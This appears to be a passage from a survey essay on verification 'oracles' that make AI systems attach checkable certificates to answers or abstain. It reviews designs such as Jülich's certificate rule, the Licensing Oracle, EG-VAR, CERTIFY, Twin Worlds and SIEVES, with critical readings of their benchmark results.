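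An earlier version of Jülich's paper lacked this safeguard. It gave the whole allegation one score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.7. If later proceedings exonerated the official and the score fell to between 0.12 and 0.29, the system would return "Denied". But an inquiry that had barely begun could also produce a low score. The current version improves on this substantially by using numerical thresholds only for quantities such as the value of the benefit.

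### Promising a certified answer every time

Abstention is inconvenient, so a company might promise both a certificate with every answer and a definite answer to every question. Jülich's design lemma shows what it would need to keep that promise. Let *p* be a yes-or-no question that the system applies to each case in a declared scope Σ. The lemma uses three definitions:

- A system is **binary-total** if, for every case in Σ, it finishes within its permitted resources and returns either "Asserted" or "Denied".
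- It is **certificate-sound** if an adequate certificate backs each of these outputs. The certificate must establish *p* when the output is "Asserted", and must establish that *p* is false when the output is "Denied".
- A **witnessed decision procedure** is a method that finishes for every case in Σ and returns one side together with an adequate certificate for it.

The lemma states that any system which is both binary-total and certificate-sound yields a witnessed decision procedure for *p* on Σ. The proof has four steps:

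1. Take any case in Σ and run the system on it. Because the system is binary-total, it stops within its resources and returns "Asserted" or "Denied".
2. Because the system is certificate-sound, its trace contains an adequate certificate for the side it returned.
3. By assumption, the trace is finite, and the contract's checks always give a result within the permitted resources. One can therefore go through the trace item by item until the certificate turns up.
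4. Return the chosen side together with that certificate. Since this works for any case in Σ, it is a witnessed decision procedure.

The contrapositive is more useful in practice. If a question has no witnessed decision procedure under the contract, no system can give definite answers in every case and certify them all.

Suppose a company promises certified answers about whether any given bridge in a country opened before 1936. If a complete official register lists the opening dates, looking them up is a decision procedure, so the company can keep its promise. If the register has gaps that no other record fills, the company can't keep it, however good its model is. A decision procedure in this sense depends on the available evidence and resources as well as on what a computer could calculate in principle.

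A system may be unable to decide whether a score meets a threshold, even if it can approximate the score to any precision. If the true score and the threshold are both exactly 0.5, successive approximations might place the score between 0.4 and 0.6, then between 0.49 and 0.51, and so on. Every interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so no finite number of refinements settles the comparison.

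The proof is short because its premises already contain most of the conclusion. The lemma also has less bearing on political allegations than its place in the paper might suggest. Jülich does not assume that the corruption case meets the lemma's conditions, because eligible institutions can reach opposing findings, neither of which proves the facts. The duty to abstain in that case comes directly from the output rule, and the lemma offers no independent argument for that rule to a critic who rejects it.

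A designer who faces a question without a witnessed decision procedure has four options:

- **Give some answers without certificates.** The system always answers, but users can no longer rely on there being checkable grounds.
- **Treat a failure to prove the claim as grounds for denying it.** The chatbot would then clear Fable simply because the committee hadn't reported yet.
- **Narrow the scope.** The company could limit its promise to bridges in the register. Jülich requires it to account publicly for this change.
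- **Keep the scope and abstain.** The system returns "Undetermined" in the open cases and explains what keeps them open.

Jülich defends the last option. Narrowing the scope can also be honest, as long as users know which questions the system no longer covers.

### Reading an abstention rate

An operator can lower a system's abstention rate by obtaining more evidence or by narrowing the system's scope, and the rate alone does not show which happened. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 questions and abstain on 40. The first chatbot's operator obtains new records that settle 20 of those 40, so it now abstains on 20 of 100 questions. The second chatbot's operator declares 25 of the 40 out of scope, so it now abstains on 15 of the remaining 75. Both abstention rates are now 20%, but the first chatbot answers 80 questions and the second still answers only 60.

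An operator could also lower the abstention rate by accepting weaker evidence or moving a threshold. Jülich therefore wants systems to record out-of-scope questions separately, and wants external auditors to oversee changes to the contract. Readers can learn little from an abstention rate unless they also know the standard of evidence, the scope and the resources behind it.

### Why reliability might not be enough

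Jülich argues that even a good track record does not justify an answer without a certificate, because many statistical guarantees describe a whole class of cases, whereas a citizen asks about one particular secretary. Williamson's lottery example illustrates a similar point.

Jülich allows certificates to include statistical evidence. For example, conformal prediction produces sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a guaranteed average rate. This guarantee can count as evidence if the contract specifies a sound way to infer the claim at issue from it.

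Certificates still require trust in a fallible process. The chatbot accepts the committee's finding because such committees count as dependable under the standard, but this one might have made a mistake. The certificate does give Fable a specific finding to dispute, that he received a certain payment on a certain date, whereas he can't do much with the statement that a model is right 99% of the time.

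The argument for certificates is therefore stronger on accountability than on accuracy. A well-calibrated model with a high confidence threshold might make just as few errors and answer more questions. Jülich's paper offers a philosophical argument and an invented case, but no experiment comparing the two approaches. In the earlier version, Jülich conceded that a fully constructive system would often abstain where an ordinary model would give a confident prediction. Someone who cares only about the number of correct answers has little reason to accept those abstentions.

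### A stricter rule for machines than for people

People make confident claims about politicians every day without producing certificates, so requiring certificates from an AI system holds it to a higher standard. There is a similar dispute over whether automated decisions should be more transparent than human ones. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is justified in some situations.

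Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects an argument by Zerilli and colleagues after splitting it into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want those systems to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because when a person and a machine are both hard to understand, there may be good reason to improve both, or to start with whichever is easier to change.

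Jülich's rule requires public grounds for a claim, which people in official roles often have to give, rather than transparency about how a model works inside. He cites Regulation B, an American credit regulation under which lenders must give applicants specific reasons for an adverse decision or provide them on request. A chatbot that tells thousands of voters whether a secretary is corrupt is arguably closer to a lender or a court than to a friend with an opinion.

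The scale and influence of language models strengthen this comparison. Jülich cites Lin and colleagues (2025), whose findings suggest that language models can shift voters' preferences, mainly by making factual claims, some of them inaccurate. He also cites Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

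Responsibility is another difference. *AI assertion* argues that only an entity that others can sanction can make assertions. A journalist who falsely accuses someone of bribery can lose a job or a lawsuit, but a chatbot can't. Jülich accepts that a certificate can't take responsibility on anyone's behalf. It can only make the grounds for an answer available to people who might then hold the operator to account.

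These arguments support a stricter rule for some chatbot answers, but Jülich's definition of "high-stakes" would apply it to a great many. The definition includes any domain where outputs can affect public deliberation, legal status, health, liberty or comparable basic interests, and he advises treating a domain as high-stakes when plausible harms to those interests remain. Read literally, the definition would also require certificates for answers to ordinary questions about medicines or tenancy agreements.

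### Who sets the standard

Jülich imagines a citizen who accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. He regards this as a strength of the design because the threshold is public, so people know what to challenge, whereas a single corruption score would hide it. He wants audited institutional policy to set the standard, with no role for the model.

This still leaves open which institution should have that power and what would make its choice legitimate. The problem is especially serious because the example requires an official finding that the payments and the leases were linked. If the secretary's allies control Congress and block the inquiry, there may never be a finding, and the chatbot will keep returning "Undetermined" however much evidence journalists uncover. A standard that accepted well-documented journalism would reduce this risk, but somebody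 would then have to decide which journalism qualifies. Jülich's rule makes such choices visible and open to challenge, but whether they are made well depends on politics.

### Finding the claims in free text

The output rule applies to a claim that someone has already identified, such as "the secretary engaged in serious corruption", but a chatbot produces paragraphs. Jülich lists as a limitation that his framework requires an earlier step to identify the claims in those paragraphs and the tests that apply to each.

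*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when users may justifiably rely on an AI system, has the same gap, because it takes a message's assertions as given and doesn't extract them from prose. It distinguishes the claims a message could express from those it asserts. Each asserted claim must have support in accepted domain knowledge, in the selected sources and in the context the system uses, as well as a link from a source to that specific claim.

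The missing step is difficult because text can suggest a conclusion without stating it. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The secretary received gifts from three executives, whose companies later won leases." Each fact might have a certificate, yet many readers would conclude that the secretary took bribes. Jülich requires certificates for descriptive statements that accompany an "Undetermined", but admits that how certified facts are selected and presented can still influence readers. He also warns that a hedged reply, such as "It is likely that he was corrupt", can serve as a verdict.

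Evidence written in prose raises a similar problem, because a digital signature can prove that a committee report is authentic but not that it supports the claim. Jülich requires a check that doesn't depend on the model that extracted the finding, through either a structured official record or documented review by an accountable checker. This is a sensible precaution, but it would make certificates slow and expensive to produce wherever institutions publish findings only as ordinary text.

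### Kim's justified acceptance paths

Jülich's approach controls what a system may tell the public. *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents* (Kim, 2026) applies a similar idea to the information an AI agent may use. The agent can accept information through observation by a tool, judgement by a person with authority, or selection of documents that meet an evidential threshold. Each path must specify what the agent could consider (the horizon), why it may accept an item (the warrant), and what it then relies on (the commitment). A rule called the Grounding Principle fixes this basis at the start of each turn.

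These checks apply earlier than Jülich's. Set 1 in the bridge example could pass all of them, and the agent could still add three years to 1931 and answer "1934". *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that information doesn't gain warrant merely by passing through a tool, an objection that also applies to the tool path. If a search tool returns a summary written by a language model, the agent may treat generated text as an observation.

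*Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) implements the document path in software. A broad search collects candidate passages, a language model decides which to admit, and the system records a "knowledge gap" when it finds nothing suitable. The test used six invented documents about two colleges, with no employment figures for one of them. Asked to compare graduate employment rates, the system reported 88% for one college and a gap for the other. An ordinary RAG system using the same model, GPT-5.2, also gave the 88% figure and noted that the other was missing. The test therefore showed a better record of the search but no reduction in false answers.

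A follow-up, *Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026), reports that earlier versions relied on word patterns and kept needing new rules as new failures appeared. It uses a separate language-model call to judge warrant, while ordinary code tracks which evidence the system has yet to find. The code can prevent the system from finishing with a search still pending, but the system relies on the language model to judge whether a passage supports the answer.

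## Oracles built from rules, proofs and databases

Some oracles reach a verdict through a fixed procedure, such as a database lookup, a proof check or a set of coded rules, rather than a language model's judgment. The same input always produces the same verdict, and other people can rerun the procedure. But the procedure works only on formal statements. Questions, answers and most documents are prose, so they must first be translated, usually by a language model.

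### Looking up each claim

The Licensing Oracle checks a model's claims against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, tested it mainly on a graph of 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States. Most of the data came from DBpedia, which extracts structured facts from Wikipedia. One triple gives the length of the Colorado River as 2,334,000 metres.

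The oracle handles a question in five steps:

1. It retrieves the relevant part of the graph.
2. A language model writes an answer with those facts in its prompt.
3. An extraction program turns the answer into triples.
4. The oracle looks up each triple in the graph and tests it against a set of constraints.
5. If every triple passes, the user receives the answer. If even one fails, the user receives "I don't know".

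The constraints use the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard for checking data in knowledge graphs. A SHACL "shape" selects items and lists conditions they must meet. The river graph has seven constraints. One requires a river's source to be higher than its mouth, and another requires every tributary to be a river.

SHACL can't determine whether a plausible claim is true. The false claim that the Colorado River is 3,000 km long would satisfy the condition that lengths be positive. SHACL also ignores any term that no shape mentions. Tesseract Academy's *Foundational Research* describes a test in which all 300 graphs containing an invented term passed. The Licensing Oracle therefore relies almost entirely on the lookup. A triple reaches the constraints only if it is already in the graph, so the constraints can catch only mistakes in the graph itself.

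The system answered 89.1% of the river questions correctly, about the same as an ordinary RAG system (89.5%). Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that it released no false answers and that every abstention was appropriate. It did equally well on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which.

The perfect scores follow largely from how the test defines them. The oracle abstains when the graph doesn't contain the claim, and the test counts an abstention as appropriate under the same condition. If the model gets a river's length wrong, the oracle replies "I don't know", and the test counts this as appropriate even when the graph contains the correct length. The questions also came from the same data as the graph, so an answer that matches the graph will nearly always count as correct.

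The oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke a constraint, although the published algorithm should reject them all. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between runs.

The comparison with RAG still suggests that abstaining benefits users. Both systems were right about 89% of the time, but on most of the remaining questions the oracle answered "I don't know", while the RAG system gave wrong answers because it had no way to abstain.

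In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) draw the much stronger conclusion from these results that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. They are replying to Kalai and colleagues, who blame hallucination on tests that penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that better incentives can't solve the problem, because a language model only continues statistical patterns in text and has no internal sign that a fact is missing.

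Their experiments don't establish this. They trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to say "I don't know", and only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. A larger model or a better training method might do well. They also never tested a change in the scoring rule. The oracle's success doesn't show why models hallucinate either, since an external check would block false answers whatever their cause.

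### Proofs that start from tool outputs

The Licensing Oracle checks one triple at a time, so it can't verify an answer that depends on several facts together. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, which can verify such answers and is designed for questions about data tables. It uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from declared axioms.

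The system has four layers:

- **Tools** run fixed queries on the table, such as finding the highest value in a column. They attest each result, which means that they record the query, the source and the answer.
- **Lifts** are rules that connect entries in the table to claims about the world. People or programs prepare them in advance for each table.
- **The Lean kernel** checks the proof and is the only part that can mark a claim as verified.
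- **A language model** chooses which tools to use, then proposes an answer and a proof.

Suppose a user asks which American state has the highest rate of new HIV infections. The system first writes the question as a formal goal, with a gap for the answer. A tool attests that a particular row has the highest rate and that its "state" column contains "alabama". A lift for this table specifies that the "state" column identifies what each row is about. From the attested facts and the lift, the model can build a proof that Alabama has the highest rate. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model receives the error message and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

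The model can't produce attestations, and the only rule that creates verified evidence requires one. So even if the model remembers that the answer is Alabama, it can't get that answer verified without consulting the table.

Ren proves that every observation in a verified proof comes from a recorded tool call, and that every other assumption comes from Lean's standard axioms, EG-VAR's library or the approved lifts. In a second theorem, Ren proves that every accepted step passes Lean's check under those axioms.

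Both theorems assume that the Lean kernel, the library of about 1,000 lines, the lifts and the software that runs the tools are sound. They do not cover whether the formal goal matches the user's question, whether a lift interprets the table correctly, or whether the data are true. Within those limits, an auditor can rerun the proof without the language model, so the proof file is close to the kind of certificate that Jülich wants.

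Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 claims from TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables, with the formal goals written in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 120 right with EG-VAR, 114 with the same tools but no Lean, and 107 with only the table in its prompt.

Ren also altered tables to contradict what the models had learned in training. When the changes were small enough to be plausible, Sonnet answered from the table on 10 of 20 questions without tools, 18 with tools and all 20 with EG-VAR. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on all 20 with tools alone. In this test, Lean made a difference only for Sonnet, which was more likely to answer from its training instead of the table.

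### Searching until the facts settle the question

EG-VAR starts with a table that contains the relevant data, but a system that searches documents also has to decide when it has found enough. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, which uses logic to make that decision. This helps with questions that depend on several facts, because a set of documents can mention every person and place in the question and still lack one of the facts.

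The method relies on Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C", with any number of conditions and one conclusion. The Horn closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them by applying the rules repeatedly. Let *S* be the facts found and *E* the rules. Start with *X* = *S* and repeat this step until *X* stops growing:

*X* ← *S* ∪ {conclusion of *r* : *r* is in *E*, and all of *r*'s conditions are in *X*}

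The evidence is sufficient if the final *X* contains an answer to the question.

Suppose someone asks whether the designer of the invented bridge lived to see it open. The documents contain three facts: Ada Holt designed the bridge, Holt died in 1940, and the bridge opened in 1935. Two rules apply:

1. If Holt designed the bridge and Holt died in 1940, then the designer died in 1940.
2. If the designer died in 1940 and the bridge opened in 1935, then the designer lived to see it open.

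The first pass adds the year of the designer's death, and the next pass adds the answer. If no document gives the opening date, the closure includes the year of death but not the answer, so the system abstains and reports that the opening date is missing.

A graph that only links related facts in pairs would connect both dates to the answer, but Zhang and Sun prove that such links can't distinguish a conclusion that needs both facts from one that either fact would support.

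CERTIFY applies the idea as follows:

1. A language model breaks the question into the facts it requires, without seeing any documents.
2. The system searches for one required fact at a time and uses each result in the next search. Once it knows that Holt designed the bridge, it can search for when Holt died.
3. A language model judges whether each passage contains the required fact.
4. An entity check guards against passages about someone else, such as a person with a similar name. The page's title must name the right subject, or a language model must confirm that the passage is about that subject.
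5. Ordinary code computes the closure. If the evidence is sufficient, the code discards every passage that the answer doesn't need, and a language model answers from the rest. Otherwise, the system abstains and lists what is missing.

Zhang and Sun prove that the decision in step 5 is sound if the search finds the necessary passages, the list of required facts is correct, and the system matches passages to facts correctly. Those conditions often fail. The search found the necessary passages for 95.1% of the questions in the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset, but for only 52.8% of those in MuSiQue.

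To test whether systems abstain at the right time, Zhang and Sun paired each answerable question with an unanswerable twin. They kept the wording the same but removed one required fact from the collection by deleting every passage they found that stated it. They also dropped questions that the models could answer from memory.

One question was which film's director was born later, *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*. CERTIFY found both directors and their birth dates, 1960 and 1899, and correctly chose *Je Fais Le Mort*. On the question's twin, which lacked the 1960 date, CERTIFY abstained and reported that date as missing, while three rival systems answered anyway.

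A system scores a point for each original question it answers correctly and each twin on which it abstains, so always abstaining scores 50%. The table compares CERTIFY with two of the eleven baselines: Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, and S2G-RAG, which uses a language model to check after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. All figures are percentages.

| System | Twins answered, 2Wiki | Score, 2Wiki | Twins answered, MuSiQue | Score, MuSiQue |
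|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | 8.2 | 78.7 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| S2G-RAG | 22.5 | 58.8 | 9.4 | 53.1 |
| Search-R1 | 90.4 | 38.2 | 81.5 | 32.1 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Much of CERTIFY's tendency to abstain came from the entity check. Without it, the system answered 20.6% of the twins on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.2% on MuSiQue. Nine of the eleven baselines, including Abstain-R1, a model trained to abstain, scored below 50% on both datasets.

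The scoring favours cautious systems because half of the questions are unanswerable. CERTIFY answered only 44.3% of the original questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22.8% on MuSiQue. Zhang and Sun calculate that for CERTIFY to do better than Search-R1, at least 19% of the questions would have to be unanswerable on MuSiQue, but only 1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The fixed procedure was also no better than a good language model at deciding whether to answer. A system that kept Search-R1's answers only when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the passages sufficient scored 78.0% and 62.1%, about the same as CERTIFY. The closure has the advantage of being able to identify what is missing. For the twins where Zhang and Sun could trace the cause of the abstention, CERTIFY named the deleted fact 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice.

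CERTIFY did worse when Zhang and Sun replaced the small collections with 21 million Wikipedia passages. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, its scores fell to 63.7% and 50.0%, even on questions that those passages had the evidence to answer. On MuSiQue, it therefore did no better than a system that always abstains.

### Rules that don't cover every case

The rule engine in *CoEvo* checks the steps in a causal argument. In one example from building maintenance, a stuck valve makes a coil cold, which cools the air supply. Each step must cite an observation or an earlier step that has passed. The engine then applies its rules and returns a pass, a violation or an abstention.

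A pass covers only one step, so a chain of passes can still end at the wrong cause. The engine's verdicts also train the model, which gains a point for a pass, loses one for a violation, and gets nothing for an abstention. When the rules don't cover a step, the model therefore gets no guidance, but it doesn't learn something false.

Experts spent 28 to 62 hours on each of the three rule sets, which contain 90 rules for industrial faults, 186 for medical diagnosis and 58 for law. On industrial faults, the trained model produced a fully correct chain of reasoning in 92.7% of cases, compared with 78.8% when votes among the model's own answers replaced the engine during training.

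Incomplete rules reduced accuracy moderately. The model got 91.8% of the chains right when trained with 90% of the rule coverage, and 85.6% when trained with 50%. The verdicts also depend on the source of the rules. A second medical rule engine, built from an independent knowledge base, agreed with the original on 91.4% of verdicts.

*CoEvo* uses the engine only during training. The finished model answers without it, so users don't benefit from the engine's ability to abstain. An operator who wanted that protection would have to run the engine on each answer.

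### From prose to formal claims

A valid proof can answer the wrong question. In the bridge example, set 1 contains only the fact that work began in 1931 and took three years. If a model translates "When did the bridge open?" into a formal question about when the builders finished, the system can prove "1934" from that set and release it as the opening date. The proof is valid, so it passes the proof checker.

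Ackermann and Emanuilov assume perfect translation in their tests. They acknowledge that extraction errors could make the oracle reject a good answer or approve a bad one, and they leave measuring such errors to future work. In the published code, the lookup requires an exact match, so a model that rounds the length of the Colorado River to 2,330 km would trigger an abstention. The oracle also checks only the claims that the extraction program finds, which is a more serious problem because the whole answer goes out unchecked if the program finds none.

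Ren measured the problem by having the language model write EG-VAR's formal goals itself. The table shows the results as percentages for the same 120 claims.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| Formal goal didn't match the claim | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Claim was ambiguous | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Benchmark's own answer was wrong | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| System abstained | 2.5 | 5.0 |
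| Model gave up | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Sonnet's perfect score thus fell to 101 out of 120, below the 114 it scored with tools alone. Ambiguous claims and benchmark errors account for seven of the lost points. Sonnet wrote the wrong goal for four claims and gave no answer to eight, whereas with tools alone it got six wrong. On these straightforward questions, Lean prevented few errors and made Sonnet lose more correct answers than it gained. The case for using Lean depends mainly on the value of a proof that others can check.

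Ren replies that mistranslation doesn't affect the guarantee that every verified answer rests on attested evidence. Further training on pairs of claims and correct formal goals could reduce the error rate. Ren hopes that publishers will eventually attach formal descriptions to their data, so that each system doesn't have to create its own.

Until then, someone must prepare the lifts, and a single table of country populations needed 63 of them. In Ren's tests, a process based on language models wrote both the lifts and the goals, so the trusted part of the system also depended on model output. Ren points out that each lift needs only one audit and can then be used for every question about that table.

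Matching a passage to a required fact is a translation step in CERTIFY, and incorrect matches account for most of its false acceptances. Gemini 2.5 Flash examined the unanswerable twins that CERTIFY had answered and found an incorrect match in 77% of them on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 52% on MuSiQue. Among the answerable questions that CERTIFY answered, it found an incorrect match in 14% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue.

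### False and missing records

Even a perfect translation can't correct a false source. One of Ren's altered tables lists Italy's gross domestic product as $50. EG-VAR passed the test by following tables like this one, so it marked false statements about the world as verified. This is correct for a system meant only to follow its source, but a user who sees the word "verified" may think the statement is true.

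The Licensing Oracle has a related weakness. DBpedia lacked some facts about rivers, so Ackermann and Emanuilov used a language model to fill them in. The model supplied about 15% of the attributes in the graph, mostly alternative names and some measurements. If the model made up an attribute, the oracle would accept the same mistake in an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov recognise this circularity and recommend testing the oracle on sources that people have checked.

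Missing facts cause a different problem, which *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) analyses mathematically. Its example asks when the baseball team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. The expected answer is 2014, when the San Francisco Giants won. Suppose a knowledge graph includes the mascot but not the championship, and a model proposes 2014.

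The graph would be the same whether the Giants' last win was in 2014 or in another year. A rule that uses only the graph must therefore either keep "2014" in both cases, even when it is false, or reject it in both, even when it is true. Li and Song conclude that no such rule can reject every unsupported false claim and also keep every true claim that the graph omits. A better search of the same graph wouldn't help, because the graph doesn't contain the year of the last win.

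The Licensing Oracle rejects all such claims, including the true ones. It rejects true answers more often when they depend on several facts. If an answer needs three facts and the system has an independent 90% chance of retrieving each, it will retrieve all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Replying "I don't know" when a fact is missing is better than treating the fact as false. But the Licensing Oracle gives the same reply when the graph contradicts the model's answer, so the user can't tell the two cases apart. Li and Song recommend four labels instead: supported, contradicted, unsupported, and out of schema (for claims the graph can't express).

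They also propose a softer way to use incomplete evidence. Each candidate answer gets a weight proportional to

*p* · e^(−λ*E*)

where *p* is the probability that the model initially gives the answer, *E* measures how poorly the answer fits the evidence, and λ sets how much the evidence counts. A strict rule in effect makes *E* infinite for any unsupported answer, which reduces its weight to zero. Li and Song give such answers a large but finite penalty, so that "2014" remains a candidate while the system looks for more evidence.

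The proposal is theoretical, and Li and Song stress that keeping a candidate doesn't justify releasing it. The weights could help a system decide what to look up next, but an oracle would still need evidence of the championship before approving "2014".

Strict rules are appropriate when the record is known to be complete for the type of fact being checked. If an official register lists every bridge in a country, a bridge's absence from it is good evidence that the bridge does not exist there. Its absence from a graph built from Wikipedia may mean only that nobody has written an article about it.

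## Oracles built from language models

A trained model can also serve as the oracle, reading the evidence and the candidate answer as ordinary text. Nobody has to translate them into a formal language first, and the model can recognise that "the mayor cut the ribbon" means that the bridge opened. But its verdict is a learned judgement, which can be wrong even when the documents are clear, and there is no written rule to consult when the verdict is wrong.

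### Supported, contradicted or left open

Many of these oracles perform natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies a passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or leaving it open. For example, the passage "The mayor opened the bridge on 4 May 1935" supports "The bridge opened in 1935", contradicts "The bridge opened in 1934", and leaves open "The bridge has four lanes". The model returns a probability for each of the three labels. Developers train NLI models on large collections of sentence pairs labelled by people, so "support" means roughly what an ordinary reader would infer, which is looser than logical entailment.

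Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built an oracle for scientific claims around an NLI model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true, usually two to four, and marks at least one of them as critical.
2. The NLI model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. The system keeps the highest probability of support, *s*ₑ, and the highest probability of contradiction, *s*ₖ, which may come from different sentences. A condition counts as contradicted if *s*ₖ reaches a fixed threshold, as supported if only *s*ₑ reaches its threshold, and otherwise as missing.
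3. Fixed rules combine the results. One contradicted critical condition refutes the claim, while support requires every critical condition to have support. Anything else gives "not enough information".
4. The system takes the largest value of |*s*ₑ − *s*ₖ| among the critical conditions as its confidence, and abstains if this is below a chosen threshold.

The fourth step has two weaknesses. Because it uses the largest value, strong evidence for one condition can make the system confident even if there is no evidence for another. The gap can also be equally small when evidence is missing and when it conflicts. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1935, set 1 might give *s*ₑ = 0.02 and *s*ₖ = 0.01, and set 3 might give 0.96 and 0.95. The gap is 0.01 both times, although set 1 lacks the date and set 3 contains two different dates. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and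 leave it to future work.

They tested the system with six language models on two datasets. PubMedQA contains biomedical questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from a paper's abstract, and SciFact contains scientific claims. They conclude that abstaining reduces errors substantially and matters more than the choice of model, but their figures only weakly support this. On PubMedQA, accuracy ranged from 35% with GPT-5.2 to 56% with Flan-T5-large, a much older and smaller model. When the system abstained on the fifth of the questions with the lowest confidence, the error rate rose slightly with all six models, for example from 44% to 46.3% with Flan-T5-large.

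On SciFact, the same amount of abstention lowered the error rate from about 60% to 50%. However, accuracy rose to 100% when Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the NLI check, which made the system return "not enough information" every time. Every claim in their test seems to have had that label. If so, an ideal oracle would have returned it for every claim, and this one wrongly supported or refuted about 60% of them.

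Splitting the claims didn't improve accuracy either. When the NLI model checked each PubMedQA question without splitting it, accuracy with GPT-5.2 rose from 35% to 55%. The argument for splitting is that it can show a user which part of a claim lacks support.

### Changing the names in the evidence

An NLI check compares an answer with the documents, but it doesn't show whether the answerer used them. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the names in the question and the documents with invented ones, then checking whether the answer changes to match.

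Suppose someone asks who designed a bridge, and a document names Ada Holt. The system replaces "Ada Holt" with "Elian Voss" throughout and also renames the bridge. An answerer that relies on the document should now reply "Elian Voss". The system converts the reply back to "Ada Holt" and compares it with the original answer. It does this with three sets of invented names, and releases the original answer only if at least two of the results match it.

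One test question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentioned only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" all five times, so a consistency check would have released the answer. With Bale's name replaced, the model answered "winger" once and twice replied that it had no information, so Twin Worlds abstained.

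Nguyen and colleagues tested Twin Worlds with three models. On FaithEval, where the passages never contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5% of the questions when simply asked and on 70% with Twin Worlds. The share rose from 25% to 64% for Llama 4 Scout and from 29% to 66% for Mistral Small. The method did little harm on two ordinary benchmarks, where it abstained on less than 3% of the questions.

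Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which two rival checks favoured answering. One check measures how consistently the model answers, and the other estimates whether the passages contain enough information. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these questions, compared with 9% and 11% for the rivals, whose rates are low largely because of how the questions were chosen. A fairer comparison is with the best of the four other methods the team tried, which abstained on 31%.

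The replacement names have to be invented. GPT-5.1's answers followed the change of names 80% of the time when the passages supported the answer, and 22% of the time when the passages only mentioned the relevant people or places. With real names as replacements, the figures were 69% and 48%, probably because the model had learned about those names too.

Twin Worlds can miss a misreading that the answerer makes consistently. If a document states that Ada Holt built the bridge, and the answerer takes this to mean that she designed it, the answerer may well give the new name every time hers is replaced and pass the test. The method also needs names to replace, so it is unsuitable for most questions about mathematics or procedures.

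### Scoring the part of an image offered as support

When a question is about an image, the evidence is the part of the picture that shows the answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, have the answerer zoom in on the regions it needs and submit these crops along with its reasoning and answer. A smaller model, called the selector, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Correctness:** how likely the answer is to be right.
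- **Localisation:** whether the crops show the relevant part of the image.
- **Coherence:** whether the answer fits what the crops show.

SIEVES multiplies the scores by weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adds them, and abstains if the total is too low. In one case, the model o3 was asked to identify an object in the foreground of a photograph but zoomed in on a can in the background, and SIEVES withheld its answer.

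Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on answers from a small model called Pixel-Reasoner. For localisation, they counted a crop as good if it covered at least 75% of the region marked as relevant. They then applied the selector, without further training, to answers from o3 and Gemini 3 Pro on five new benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions each system could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. The comparison selector is the same model trained to predict correctness alone.

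| Benchmark | Error limit | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini, correctness only | Gemini, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details) | 5% | 0.0 | 23.1 | 40.7 | 95.0 |
| HR-Bench-8k (large photographs) | 1% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 20% | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
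| AdVQA (deliberately difficult questions) | 10% | 3.8 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

SIEVES did better in every case, but it usually still had to abstain on most questions. The 95% for Gemini is less impressive because Gemini got 94.3% of the V* Bench answers right without the selector, so the selector had to remove very few to meet the limit.

The extra scores help mainly with unfamiliar material. On questions similar to those in training, the two selectors had almost the same average coverage with Pixel-Reasoner, 26.6% for SIEVES and 26.7% for the other. On the five new benchmarks, SIEVES averaged 27.0% and the other selector averaged 24.1%.

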